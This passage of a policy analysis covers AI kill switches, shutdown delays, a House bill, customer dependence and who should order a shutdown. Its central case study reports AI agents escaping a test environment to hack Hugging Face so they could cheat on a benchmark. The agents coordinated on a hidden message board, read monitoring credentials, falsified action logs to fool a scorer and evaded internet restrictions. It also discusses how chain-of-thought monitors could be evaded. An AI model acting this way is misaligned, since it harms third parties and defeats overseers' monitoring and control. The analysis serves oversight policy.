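| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | August 7, 2025 | The same day | Less than a day |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 12, 2026, 5:21 pm | 9:59 pm for one API customer | 4 hours 38 minutes |
| Opus 4.6 (fast) in Copilot | June 18, 2026 | June 29, 2026 | 11 days |
| Six models in Copilot | July 31, 2026 | September 1, 2026 | 32 days |

Only the second row gives the full time from the start of the process. OpenAI and GitHub must have decided before they made their announcements, so their withdrawals took longer than the table shows. The long gaps in the last two rows are notice periods for customers.

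In one of its withdrawals, GitHub kept Claude Sonnet 4.6 for individual subscribers on annual plans after removing it for others. GitHub could do this easily because it knows which plan each customer has, whereas Anthropic didn't know its customers' nationalities.

The operator cooperated in each of these cases. Anthropic publicly objected to Lutnick's order but obeyed it within hours, and Amazon helped. If Anthropic had refused, the government would have had to seek penalties or a court order based on a disputed theory of what counts as an export, and Fable 5 could have stayed online during the dispute.

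## Whether the operator notices in time to use the switch

Anthropic took 4 hours and 38 minutes to cut off a Fable 5 customer, and it had a letter naming the models from the start. An operator whose model starts causing harm on its own may get no such notice, and it can't use even a good shutdown procedure until it discovers the harm.

The time a harmful model keeps running is the sum of three delays:

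- Noticing lasts from the first harmful act until an alarm or a person tells the operator that something is wrong.
- Deciding lasts from then until somebody orders a stop.
- Stopping lasts from the order until the last copy has stopped.

Suppose an agent running on Tern starts breaking into a hospital's computers at 09:00 on Tuesday. Harbour's staff get an alert at 09:00 on Thursday, its managers order a shutdown at 13:00, and the last copy stops 44 minutes later. The agent has then had 52 hours and 44 minutes to act, and the shutdown itself took 1.4 percent of that time. Halving the 48 hours Harbour took to notice would save a day, compared with 22 minutes from halving the shutdown time.

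Whether operators lose more time noticing a problem or deciding to stop it varies from case to case. Knight Capital's staff delayed the decision by looking for the cause of the runaway trades before stopping them. In most of the AI incidents of 2026, noticing the problem was by far the longest delay.

### The July breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for ways to cheat on the test.

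Most of these dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26. Times are in UTC.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and internet access that OpenAI had not allowed |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage and takes the affected internal service offline |
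| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| July 11, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server first gives an agent confidential data |
| July 11, 16:07 | An agent first runs a command on a Hugging Face server |
| July 13 | Hugging Face locks the agents out |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| July 19, 12:03 | An alert at OpenAI starts the investigation that leads to the agents |
| July 19, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the tests |
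| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI took 8 days, 7 hours and 25 minutes to notice, counted from the first leak to the alert of July 19. It took another 5 hours and 34 minutes to decide. Noticing therefore accounts for 97 percent of the time before OpenAI started to stop anything. The share would be slightly higher if counted from 02:28 on July 9, where Hugging Face's own reconstruction begins, as quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

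The agents moved much faster than that, going from running code on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of Hugging Face's machines in under 13 hours. To prevent this, OpenAI would have had to notice, decide what to do and stop the agents within about a day of the first leak. If deciding had taken as long as it did on July 19, OpenAI would have had less than 19 hours to both notice and stop them.

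OpenAI used its switch six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Around 01:30 on July 12, many of them stopped at the same moment, including the ones that coordinated the rest. The investigators think an outside process probably killed them. OpenAI's timeline records no response that night, so the shutdown may have been luck. Hugging Face ended the attack on July 13 by locking out the remaining agents.

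The victim thus noticed the attack at least six days before the operator did. It couldn't tell the operator because, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company didn't know which model had powered the attack. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a worried customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data. On July 20, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that OpenAI's agents had collected. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) points out that OpenAI discovered its own role when it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

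The late response still did some good. Between July 13 and 19 the agents had turned to OpenAI's own network, and the July 19 alert came from there. Responding in five and a half hours is quick for a company on a Sunday, but slow for an intrusion like this one. While staff investigated that afternoon, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

OpenAI engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. The independent investigation, by Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, didn't cover OpenAI's half of the timeline. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded its safeguards and its response, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. OpenAI's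 account is unflattering enough to be fairly credible, but the July 19 times come from its own report.

### The earlier warnings

The eight-day figure holds only if OpenAI noticed nothing before July 19. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

The clearest alert came on June 27, within a day of agents gaining administrator access to an internal service. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using the service as a message board. They could have stopped the test but let it run. Counted from that alert, the decision took 22 days, by far the longest delay.

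Staff can notice a problem without the decision-makers knowing about it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't know about the message board or see why it mattered, although an internal team had observed such activity in late May.

OpenAI interrupted the tests on July 5 and 6. It rebuilt the damaged service, closed the weakness it had found and resumed testing on July 7. Agents were back on the internet at 12:06 a.m. on July 8. The shutdown had worked, but OpenAI restarted the tests before it understood what had gone wrong. A longer pause would probably have prevented the breach, and would only have delayed an internal test.

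### What OpenAI stopped

| What OpenAI stopped | When | Time since the July 19 alert |
|---|---|---|
| Running ExploitGym tests (start of the stop) | July 19, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| New ExploitGym tests | By July 20 | Under 36 hours |
| Work using the main model's family, as first reported | By July 23 | Under 5 days |
| All training and inference related to the main model, and its derivatives | July 25 | About 6 days |
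| One more version from the same family | July 29 | About 10 days |

The main model was an internal research prototype. OpenAI also locked away its weights and those of related versions. Customers kept access to GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercial model that had played a smaller part.

The last three rows show that stopping can also take a long time. Harbour's shutdown took 44 minutes, starting from a complete list of what had to stop. OpenAI reported that the family was shut down by July 23, then found another version running six days later. Noticing took a little under 60 percent of the total time if the shutdown ended on July 25, or about 45 percent if it ended on July 29.

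OpenAI says it is now developing a tool to find and halt tests across the company by agent, model workload or task, so that responders can do it "quickly and conclusively". This is also evidence against the claim that operators can already stop whatever they run. Supporters of a capability duty could fairly cite it, although it concerns internal research rather than the service customers use.

Outsiders have little proof that the main model is off. OpenAI (2026) said on July 28 that it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype. It also said its own researchers couldn't use the model, but it told this to Wijk and colleagues, who could not verify it.

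### Medicare and the Anthropic tests

On June 18, 2026, an AI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The operator learned of it in August, 44 to 74 days later. The Australian government learned of it on September 10, another 10 to 40 days after the operator did.

The agent's session had probably ended long before August, so a kill switch would have been useless by then. The government could still have checked its records and changed its passwords, but only once it knew. A delay in telling the victim can therefore extend the harm, even though it doesn't keep a model running.

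Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, some as far back as April. The disclosure therefore came 91 to 120 days after the first breach, but Anthropic may have noticed earlier, since companies usually investigate before they publish. Anadolu Agency reported that software published by Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Such programs can keep running after the model stops.

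These incidents are a small and biased sample, because an operator that notices within minutes and stops its model before it does any harm may never make the news. The incidents still show that weeks can pass before a leading developer learns what its agents have done.

### Would H.R. 9917 have covered the breach?

The bill applies to large companies that sell access to expensive models, and it excludes incidents during "structured testing". OpenAI is almost certainly one of these companies, but the breach began inside a test, and only one of the two models involved was for sale.

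Read narrowly, the bill wouldn't have applied, because it excludes testing. The agents were working on ExploitGym tasks in an environment that OpenAI had built for testing, and they kept working on them while they attacked Hugging Face. Even without the testing exclusion, the bill wouldn't have covered nearly all of the attackers, because the main model had no outside customers and Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95 percent of the agents to it.

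The opposite reading is that the test ended when the agents left the controlled environment that the exclusion requires. Hugging Face's servers were real, and OpenAI didn't control them. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, and its agents ran code on a Hugging Face server and copied private data. The prototype might count too, because one clause refers to any covered technology "of" a covered company.

Virtualization & Cloud Review reported that the sponsors cited the breach when they announced the bill, so they evidently wanted it to cover such cases. A court would give the announcement some weight at most, because the bill's wording is older.

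The contrary reading seems better for GPT-5.6 Sol, because otherwise a developer could exempt any attack by calling it a test. That reading is doubtful for the prototype. Oddly, the department could then order OpenAI to restrict the model behind about 5 percent of the agents, but perhaps not the model behind the rest. Congress could fix both problems by covering models that a company uses only internally and by ending the exclusion when a model acts outside the test environment.

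The agents' conduct would also have to match one of the bill's four kinds of incident. No available figure puts the damage at $100 million, but the agents' escape from the test environment looks like the loss-of-control scenario, because they got around restrictions to pursue a goal OpenAI hadn't intended. Concealment might also qualify, since Wijk and colleagues found falsified records of agents' actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined. But these falsifications were small trials meant to fool an automated scorer, and a lawyer could argue that a scorer isn't a monitoring mechanism.

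Even full coverage would hardly have shortened the delays. OpenAI made the connection on July 20, so the bill's 15-day deadline would have required a report by August 4, two weeks after the company told the public. The department couldn't have ordered a shutdown during the attack because nobody knew whom to send the order to.

Starting the 15-day reporting period earlier would have helped a little. If OpenAI "learned" of an incident from the June 27 alert, its report was due on July 12, the day after the first leak. If it learned in late May, the report was due around June 10. The May activity also happened in training, which the testing exclusion doesn't clearly cover. But companies don't report incidents they consider minor, and OpenAI's responders hadn't recognised either event as an emergency.

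### Which rules would shorten the first two delays

Monitoring most directly affects whether the operator notices in time. OpenAI already had systems that scanned a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, for signs of misconduct. They covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not the tests in which the breach began. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

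That claim warrants some caution because OpenAI tested the system itself, after using hindsight to improve it on the behaviour it was looking for. Still, the agents wrote quite openly about what they were doing, and Wijk and colleagues saw them try to falsify their actions but not their reasoning. A monitor that reads reasoning would therefore have had plenty of evidence in this case. A future model that writes less, or less honestly, would be harder to catch.

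An alert does little good if responders ignore it, as they did on June 27. Under OpenAI's new rule, staff must pause the activity that triggered one of the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June responders had confirmed that the activity was real, so the rule would have required a pause if the alert had ranked among the most severe. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers an alert.

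A strict default makes more work for staff when the monitor is wrong. Suppose OpenAI runs 30,000 agents and the monitor wrongly raises a severe alert about one in a thousand. Staff then get 30 false alarms and, at half an hour each, spend 15 hours on them. Tired responders might start dismissing alerts, so a rule for monitoring also has to cover accuracy and staffing.

H.R. 9917 leaves detection mostly to companies. Worse, its reporting deadline starts when a company learns of an incident, so a company that watches its models less closely has less to report. A duty to monitor would remove that advantage. It could also cover internal tests and training, where these incidents began.

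Reporting rules work more slowly. Even the 48 hours in California's proposal is longer than the agents needed at Hugging Face. Reports mainly help by warning other companies to search their own records and by putting victims in touch with operators. Hugging Face told OpenAI on July 20 that the name of an OpenAI server had turned up in its investigation. If it had found that name earlier and known whom at OpenAI to ask, the two companies might have made the connection days sooner.

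A duty to report warnings internally could help a company decide sooner. If the team that saw the message board in May had been required to tell the security leaders, those leaders would have known about it on July 5. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says that METR, which has documented 44 incidents of agent misbehaviour at major developers, wants companies to track such incidents systematically. Such a record would make it harder to treat the second and third warnings as a surprise.

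Outside evaluators are poorly placed to notice a fast attack. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of computing for AI analysis, and they warn that the AI agents they relied on made errors. Evaluators would be more useful when a company is deciding whether to continue. On July 7, someone with no stake in finishing the tests could have asked whether OpenAI understood the damage it had just repaired. That would help only if the evaluator saw the evidence and the company had to wait for an answer. METR also wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigation of the worst incidents, which should improve later decisions but would come too late to affect the one at hand.

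Monitoring combined with a default pause would have helped the most in July, because it is the only one of these measures that could have worked within the hours available.

### The pauses that followed

OpenAI's response extended beyond the models involved in the breach. In August, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security and safety work. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. OpenAI said the stricter safeguards were partly due to the abilities of its upcoming Astra model.

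It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning training and for all tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For Astra-class models, it also requires monitoring during any other inference with tools. Clearer rules are meant to settle who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, the decision that went wrong on July 7.

Anthropic said on August 31 that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks.

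OpenAI's changes didn't prevent another escape. On September 20, an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run, and by September 25 it had announced a much wider pause, covering other training, tests and tool use by its most capable models. But the Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. If the September escape prompted the pause, the pause came within five days. In the spring and summer, almost eight weeks had passed between the first sighting of the message board and the order to stop the tests.

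## What a shutdown costs and who may order it

An operator that notices in time that a model is dangerous may still hesitate to shut it down, because customers depend on it and may not come back. A government that orders the shutdown doesn't lose those customers, so it may act too readily, or for reasons that have little to do with safety.

### How customers come to depend on one model

Suppose a hospital starts using Tern to draft discharge letters, which doctors check and correct. The drafts are good, so the hospital doesn't replace two typists who leave. Its engineers spend months rewording Tern's instructions until it gets the medication lists right. A year later, other models could probably do the job, but the hospital would have to repeat much of that work before trusting one.

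A bank that uses Tern to sort fraud alerts faces a further obstacle, because its risk department will probably want to test any replacement before using it. If a software firm builds its product on Tern, its customers depend on Tern too, and some may not know it. A hospital might buy dictation software from one firm and billing software from another to avoid relying on a single supplier, yet lose both at once because both run on Tern.

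Going back to people after a shutdown is hard. If an insurer receives 6,000 claim letters a day and a person needs five minutes to summarize each, the work takes 500 hours a day, or 63 people working eight hours each. The insurer may have employed those people before it bought Tern, but it won't have them on the first workday after a shutdown.

Losses can also spread beyond Tern's customers. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) points out that power grids and financial systems are highly interconnected. If a bank stopped approving payments because its fraud checks were down, shops that don't use Tern would lose sales.

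The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 was a mild test of how a shutdown affects users. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, too short a time for a hospital to reorganize its work around it, and Anthropic's older models kept running. Shutting down a model that businesses had used for a year would be far more disruptive. Security teams probably suffered most, because Mythos 5 was meant for them and they lost it for two weeks. The think tank CEPA concludes that an order intended to stop cyberattacks hurt the people who defend against them. According to Mondaq, the order also cut off the UK "without any warning".

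### Falling back to an older model

A customer that loses one model can often use another. Law professor Thinh Nguyen says in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that he could switch from OpenAI to Anthropic, then to other American companies, then to a Chinese model.

Changing the model's name in a program's settings takes seconds, but the program may not work afterward. The older model may accept only shorter texts, format its answers differently or need other instructions. The insurer's program might read the claim amount from the first line of every summary and fail when the older model puts it on the third.

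An operator that shuts down a model needs enough capacity to serve that model's customers with another one. Suppose customers send 1,000 requests a minute to Tern and 100 to Petrel, an older Harbour model whose running copies can handle 200. If Harbour redirected all of Tern's requests to Petrel, Petrel would receive 1,100 a minute and could answer only 18 percent of them. Harbour would have to load more copies of Petrel onto the machines that had been running Tern, so it should keep those machines instead of returning them to the cloud company, as it might in an ordinary teardown. Until the new copies were running, it could serve hospitals first.

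Harbour also has to choose between redirecting requests to another model and letting them fail. In June, Anthropic returned an error that suggested an older model and left customers to decide whether to switch. Automatic redirection keeps more services running, but some customers may not realize that a weaker model is answering. That hardly matters for claim letters, but if a hospital uses Tern to check drug doses, an error that sends the question to a pharmacist is probably safer.

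Under a proposal called "safe fallback", regulators would require AI providers to have a tested plan for taking a model offline without seriously damaging the work that depends on it, much as hospitals must have backup power. In the proposal's main example, a company relies on a model to watch for intrusions, and the developer receives credible reports that copies of the model are planning an attack. The developer notifies its customers, sends their requests to an older model and adjusts the instructions to suit it. The company puts human security experts on call. After fixing the problem, the developer restores the newer model.

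The case for requiring developers to prepare is that they would otherwise do too little, because they keep the profits from normal operation while society bears much of the harm from a catastrophe. The proposal's weak point is that it largely leaves open what customers should use instead, since a weaker model may be unable to do the job and a similar one may have the same fault.

Automatic fallback to another model keeps a hospital running, but it would also keep an agent's attack running. Harbour would have to exclude suspicious accounts from the redirection and warn competitors about them, because it can't stop those accounts from moving elsewhere.

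The draft text of H.R. 9917 from the US House of Representatives would have CISA consider measures including "transitioning an operation dependent on such technology" to a backup. CISA's rule would apply to Harbour, but the operation usually belongs to a customer. Harbour could keep Petrel ready and redirect requests to it, but it couldn't make a hospital test whether the drafts still listed the right medicines.

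The provision does have one advantage over a shutdown order, which is that its measures would apply when there was evidence of a credible risk, whereas DHS could issue an order only after an incident. If CISA adopted the provision, Harbour might have to start moving customers to Petrel while Tern was still under investigation.

### What contracts say about suspension

Cloud contracts commonly let the supplier suspend a service immediately if the law requires it or if continuing would create a security risk. They also tend to exclude these suspensions from the supplier's uptime promise and to cap its liability for any failure, often at the fees the customer paid over the previous year.

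A promise of 99.9 percent uptime allows about 43 minutes of interruption in a 30-day month. An 18-day suspension like Fable 5's is 600 times as long. But if Harbour's contract excludes suspensions ordered by a government, the insurer gets no compensation. Without the exclusion, the cap would still limit an insurer that paid Harbour $20,000 a month to recovering $240,000, even if it had spent $1 million on temporary staff.

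These terms protect a developer that stops a dangerous model, but they leave customers to bear the losses from a needless shutdown. A customer with bargaining power could ask for a named older model that Harbour keeps available, a yearly test of switching to it, and notice by phone as well as email. These would be more useful than damages. Small customers usually have to accept the standard terms and arrange their own fallback.

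### Appealing an order under H.R. 9917

Suppose DHS orders Harbour to stop Tern at 22:00 on a Friday. Harbour has 48 hours, until 22:00 on Sunday, to ask for reconsideration. DHS then has five days to answer, and if it doesn't, the bill treats the request as refused. Tern stays off throughout, because the request doesn't pause the order. If both sides use all their time, the answer comes a week after the order. A company with $500 million a year in revenue from the model would lose almost $10 million in sales in that week.

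Harbour can also ask the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review the order. It must file within 60 days of the order itself, so waiting for DHS uses up some of that time. The text does not require Harbour to ask DHS first.

Counting silence as refusal helps Harbour in one way, because DHS can't block an appeal by never answering. But it also lets DHS refuse without giving a reason or looking at Harbour's evidence again.

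The bill sets no deadline for the court and doesn't say whether an appeal pauses the order. Harbour could ask the judges to suspend the order, but the same court refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic and took almost seven months to rule on it. The judges might move faster on a shutdown, but a company that took seven months to win its case could find that its customers had left and its model was out of date. Since the bill has no clause on ending an order, Harbour couldn't count on getting Tern back before it won its case.

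Only the company that receives the order has this right of appeal, so a hospital that lost Tern under H.R. 9917 would have to sue under some other law or hope that Harbour appealed. In June, Legion LegalTech, one of Anthropic's customers, went to court over the directive. War on the Rocks quotes its complaint, which says the directive "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest".

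### Suspended accounts and secrecy

The bill would require Harbour to be able to suspend any account, user or pattern of use that the Secretary of Homeland Security identifies as posing a risk. The risk can be of "a violation of law or the terms of service" and needn't be catastrophic.

That is a weak standard for cutting someone off from a widely used tool. For example, a newspaper might use Tern to sort leaked government documents. An official could say that handling the documents risks breaking the law, or that the work violates a vague clause in Harbour's terms. The newspaper would have no right under the bill to see the evidence or to appeal.

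The text doesn't clearly let the Secretary do this. It requires Harbour to have the technical ability to suspend such accounts, but the only explicit power to order a suspension applies after a covered incident, and the order must be proportionate. On a narrow reading, the Secretary could name the newspaper's account and Harbour could decline to suspend it. But Harbour might not want to rely on that reading, because the Secretary's department would audit it. Congress could remove the doubt by deleting the reference to laws and terms of service and giving suspended users a way to appeal.

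Secrecy would make abuse harder to detect. The bill's exemption from disclosure laws protects trade secrets and details that attackers could use, but it would also hide an incident report that showed the government's case was weak. The exemption doesn't cover the order itself, and Harbour would have to tell affected users about the order where practicable. The bill sets no date for DHS's report to Congress and doesn't require the department to publish it.

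### The fear of political use

Critics of a shutdown power can point out that Commerce acted against Anthropic by letter in June without such a power. The R Street Institute objects that Commerce published no criteria, gave no notice, and relied on a third party's claim. It adds that Commerce put no similar controls on GPT-5.5, although the same jailbreak worked on it. About two weeks before the letter, the president had finalized an executive order that barred mandatory licensing of the most advanced models. R Street warns that any later administration could use the letter as a precedent against a company it finds inconvenient.

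Anthropic was already in dispute with the administration over military uses of Claude. The digital-rights group EFF says the government has repeatedly singled the company out for arbitrary sanctions. According to Rozenshtein, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable abilities.

This is good evidence that the order was selective, but weaker evidence of a political motive. The complaint came from Amazon, an investor with no obvious reason to hurt Anthropic, and the government lifted the controls within three weeks. Outsiders can't settle the question because the government never had to explain why it treated one model differently from another.

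Supporters of H.R. 9917 cite the same events in its favor. Ted Lieu says in the announcement quoted by Reason that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* reports that the sponsors cited Commerce's use of export controls when they introduced the bill, and names four AI safety groups that support it.

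The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, judged the June order by whether companies could know the rules, adapt to them in advance and rely on officials to act within the law. H.R. 9917 would do better on all three because it lists the grounds for an order, gives companies time to prepare and names the official who decides.

The bill would not replace the improvised powers, though, because it leaves export controls as they are. An administration that couldn't show a covered incident could send another letter like Lutnick's. To prevent that, Congress would have to explicitly bar officials from using trade law to shut down a hosted model.

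The bill's definitions also leave room for selective use. Even an agent that changes its own payment limit may count as a loss-of-control incident, so DHS could have records of minor incidents at every large developer, each of which would justify some kind of order. An official who wanted to hurt one company could act on its incidents and ignore everyone else's. The proportionality requirement would make a full shutdown hard to defend in court, but Harbour would first have to win its case. The two officials DHS must consult offer little protection, because the president appoints them both.

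Frazier and Klaassen (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. H.R. 9917 specifies who would decide, but only loosely defines what would be shut off and when.

### Amodei's blocking power

Two days before he received Lutnick's letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model that third-party assessment finds unacceptably risky. In the essay, which Rozenshtein quotes, he also called for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a similar power for models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, and warns against making that power too broad.

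Unlike H.R. 9917, the power would let officials act before a model had caused an incident, and it would require outside experts to examine the model first. In June, such experts could have tested the jailbreak on Fable 5 and on GPT-5.5 and told the government whether Fable 5 was any worse. War on the Rocks likewise blames the lack of a trusted, standardized process for evaluating the claim.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to protect its own dominance. The accusation has some merit, since a large company can afford outside testing more easily than a small one. But Amodei was also offering the government power over his own models, and he has reason to want that power clearly limited.

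### Trump's opposition

President Trump was once open to a kill switch. Asked in April about government safeguards including one, he said there "should be", according to Financial Express' *Donald Trump proposes a ‘kill switch’ for AI* (2026). KBC's *Trump says AI safety fears a ‘hoax’* reports that by September he was calling fears about AI safety a "hoax". His remark came after Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark suggested that a kill switch, checkable by a third party, might need to be mandatory.

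Trump argues that new rules would help China and that he needs no new powers. "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" he wrote, as quoted in WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He thinks the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that two weeks later he and several AI companies signed an accord that provides for internal and external reviews.

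He is right that the government can already have a model shut down, as it showed in June. But critics of the June order worry about that power because it depends on the president's judgment. It offers no protection if his judgment is bad, and the next president will inherit it. If H.R. 9917 is blocked, the government could still shut models down, and companies would have to guess when and how it might do so.

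Trump's position matters because he can veto H.R. 9917. Before the midterm elections, he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). He was threatening Democratic bills in general, but this one has a Republican sponsor. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the next Senate, so up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join them.

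### A company, a Secretary or a judge

Whoever decides on a shutdown could mistakenly stop a harmless model or leave a dangerous one running. Which mistake is more likely depends partly on who bears the losses from each.

Suppose that shutting Tern down for a week would cost everyone together $100 million. If Tern is dangerous, leaving it running would cause $5 billion of harm, all of which a shutdown would prevent. Harbour would bear $50 million of the cost of a shutdown, and would have to pay $500 million in damages if it left a dangerous model running. A shutdown is worth its cost when the probability of danger is higher than the cost divided by the harm:

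- for everyone together: $100 million ÷ $5 billion = 2 percent
- for Harbour: $50 million ÷ $500 million = 10 percent

At a 5 percent probability, Harbour would save money by keeping Tern running, even though everyone together would be better off if it stopped. Greater liability would narrow this gap between Harbour's interest and everyone's. David Sacks told AI companies in September that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack, and that they did not need permission to slow down. A tested backup would also help. If it reduced Harbour's loss from a shutdown to $10 million, Harbour would have reason to stop Tern at any probability above 2 percent.

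The Secretary would bear neither loss, so the calculation can't be used to predict what he or she would do. Fear of blame could lead the Secretary to order a shutdown at a 1 percent chance of disaster, while friendship with the company's owners could delay the order until the chance reached 30 percent. A judge has less at stake, but one who required proof that disaster was more likely than not would wait until the chance passed 50 percent. In emergencies, judges can also consider how bad the harm would be, which should lower that threshold.

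A company can act fastest because it controls the machines. After the alert of July 19, OpenAI needed about five and a half hours to decide. Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners. H.R. 9917 would add consultation with two other officials. A judge can issue an emergency order within a day or so if the lawyers are ready, but a full ruling takes months. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the courts are the realistic route to a shutdown when companies won't act voluntarily, but warns that a court order takes time.

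The company usually has the best evidence too, such as logs and the model's written reasoning, but it can misread or ignore that evidence, as OpenAI's responders did on June 27. The logs can also be false. Colgan and colleagues describe a scenario in which a firm builds an agent on a licensed model, and the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations while sending the firm falsified records. The firm sees nothing wrong, so a victim would have to raise the alarm. A government office that collected reports from many victims might spot the pattern sooner.

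Anyone who orders a shutdown also needs to know what to shut down. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists the questions an official would have to answer, including where the incident comes from, what the least disruptive way to stop it is, and who controls that mechanism. Harbour's engineers could answer most of them about Tern from memory. A Secretary would have to phone Harbour, and a judge would have to rely on what the two sides submitted.

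| | Company | Secretary | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes to hours after an alert | Hours to days | About a day for an emergency order, months for a full ruling |
| Best evidence | Its own logs and staff | Reports from companies, victims and intelligence agencies | Evidence that each side can challenge |
| More likely mistake | Leaving a dangerous model running | Either, depending on politics | Leaving a dangerous model running while the case continues |
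| Who can correct it | The Secretary or a judge | A judge | A higher court |

A law could let the Secretary's shutdown order take effect at once but lapse after 14 days unless the government persuaded a judge to extend it. Under H.R. 9917, the order stands unless the company goes to court and wins. With a 14-day limit, the government would have had to show a judge its evidence against Fable 5 by June 26. A developer with a dangerous model would gain little by stalling, because the model would stay off while the judge decided.
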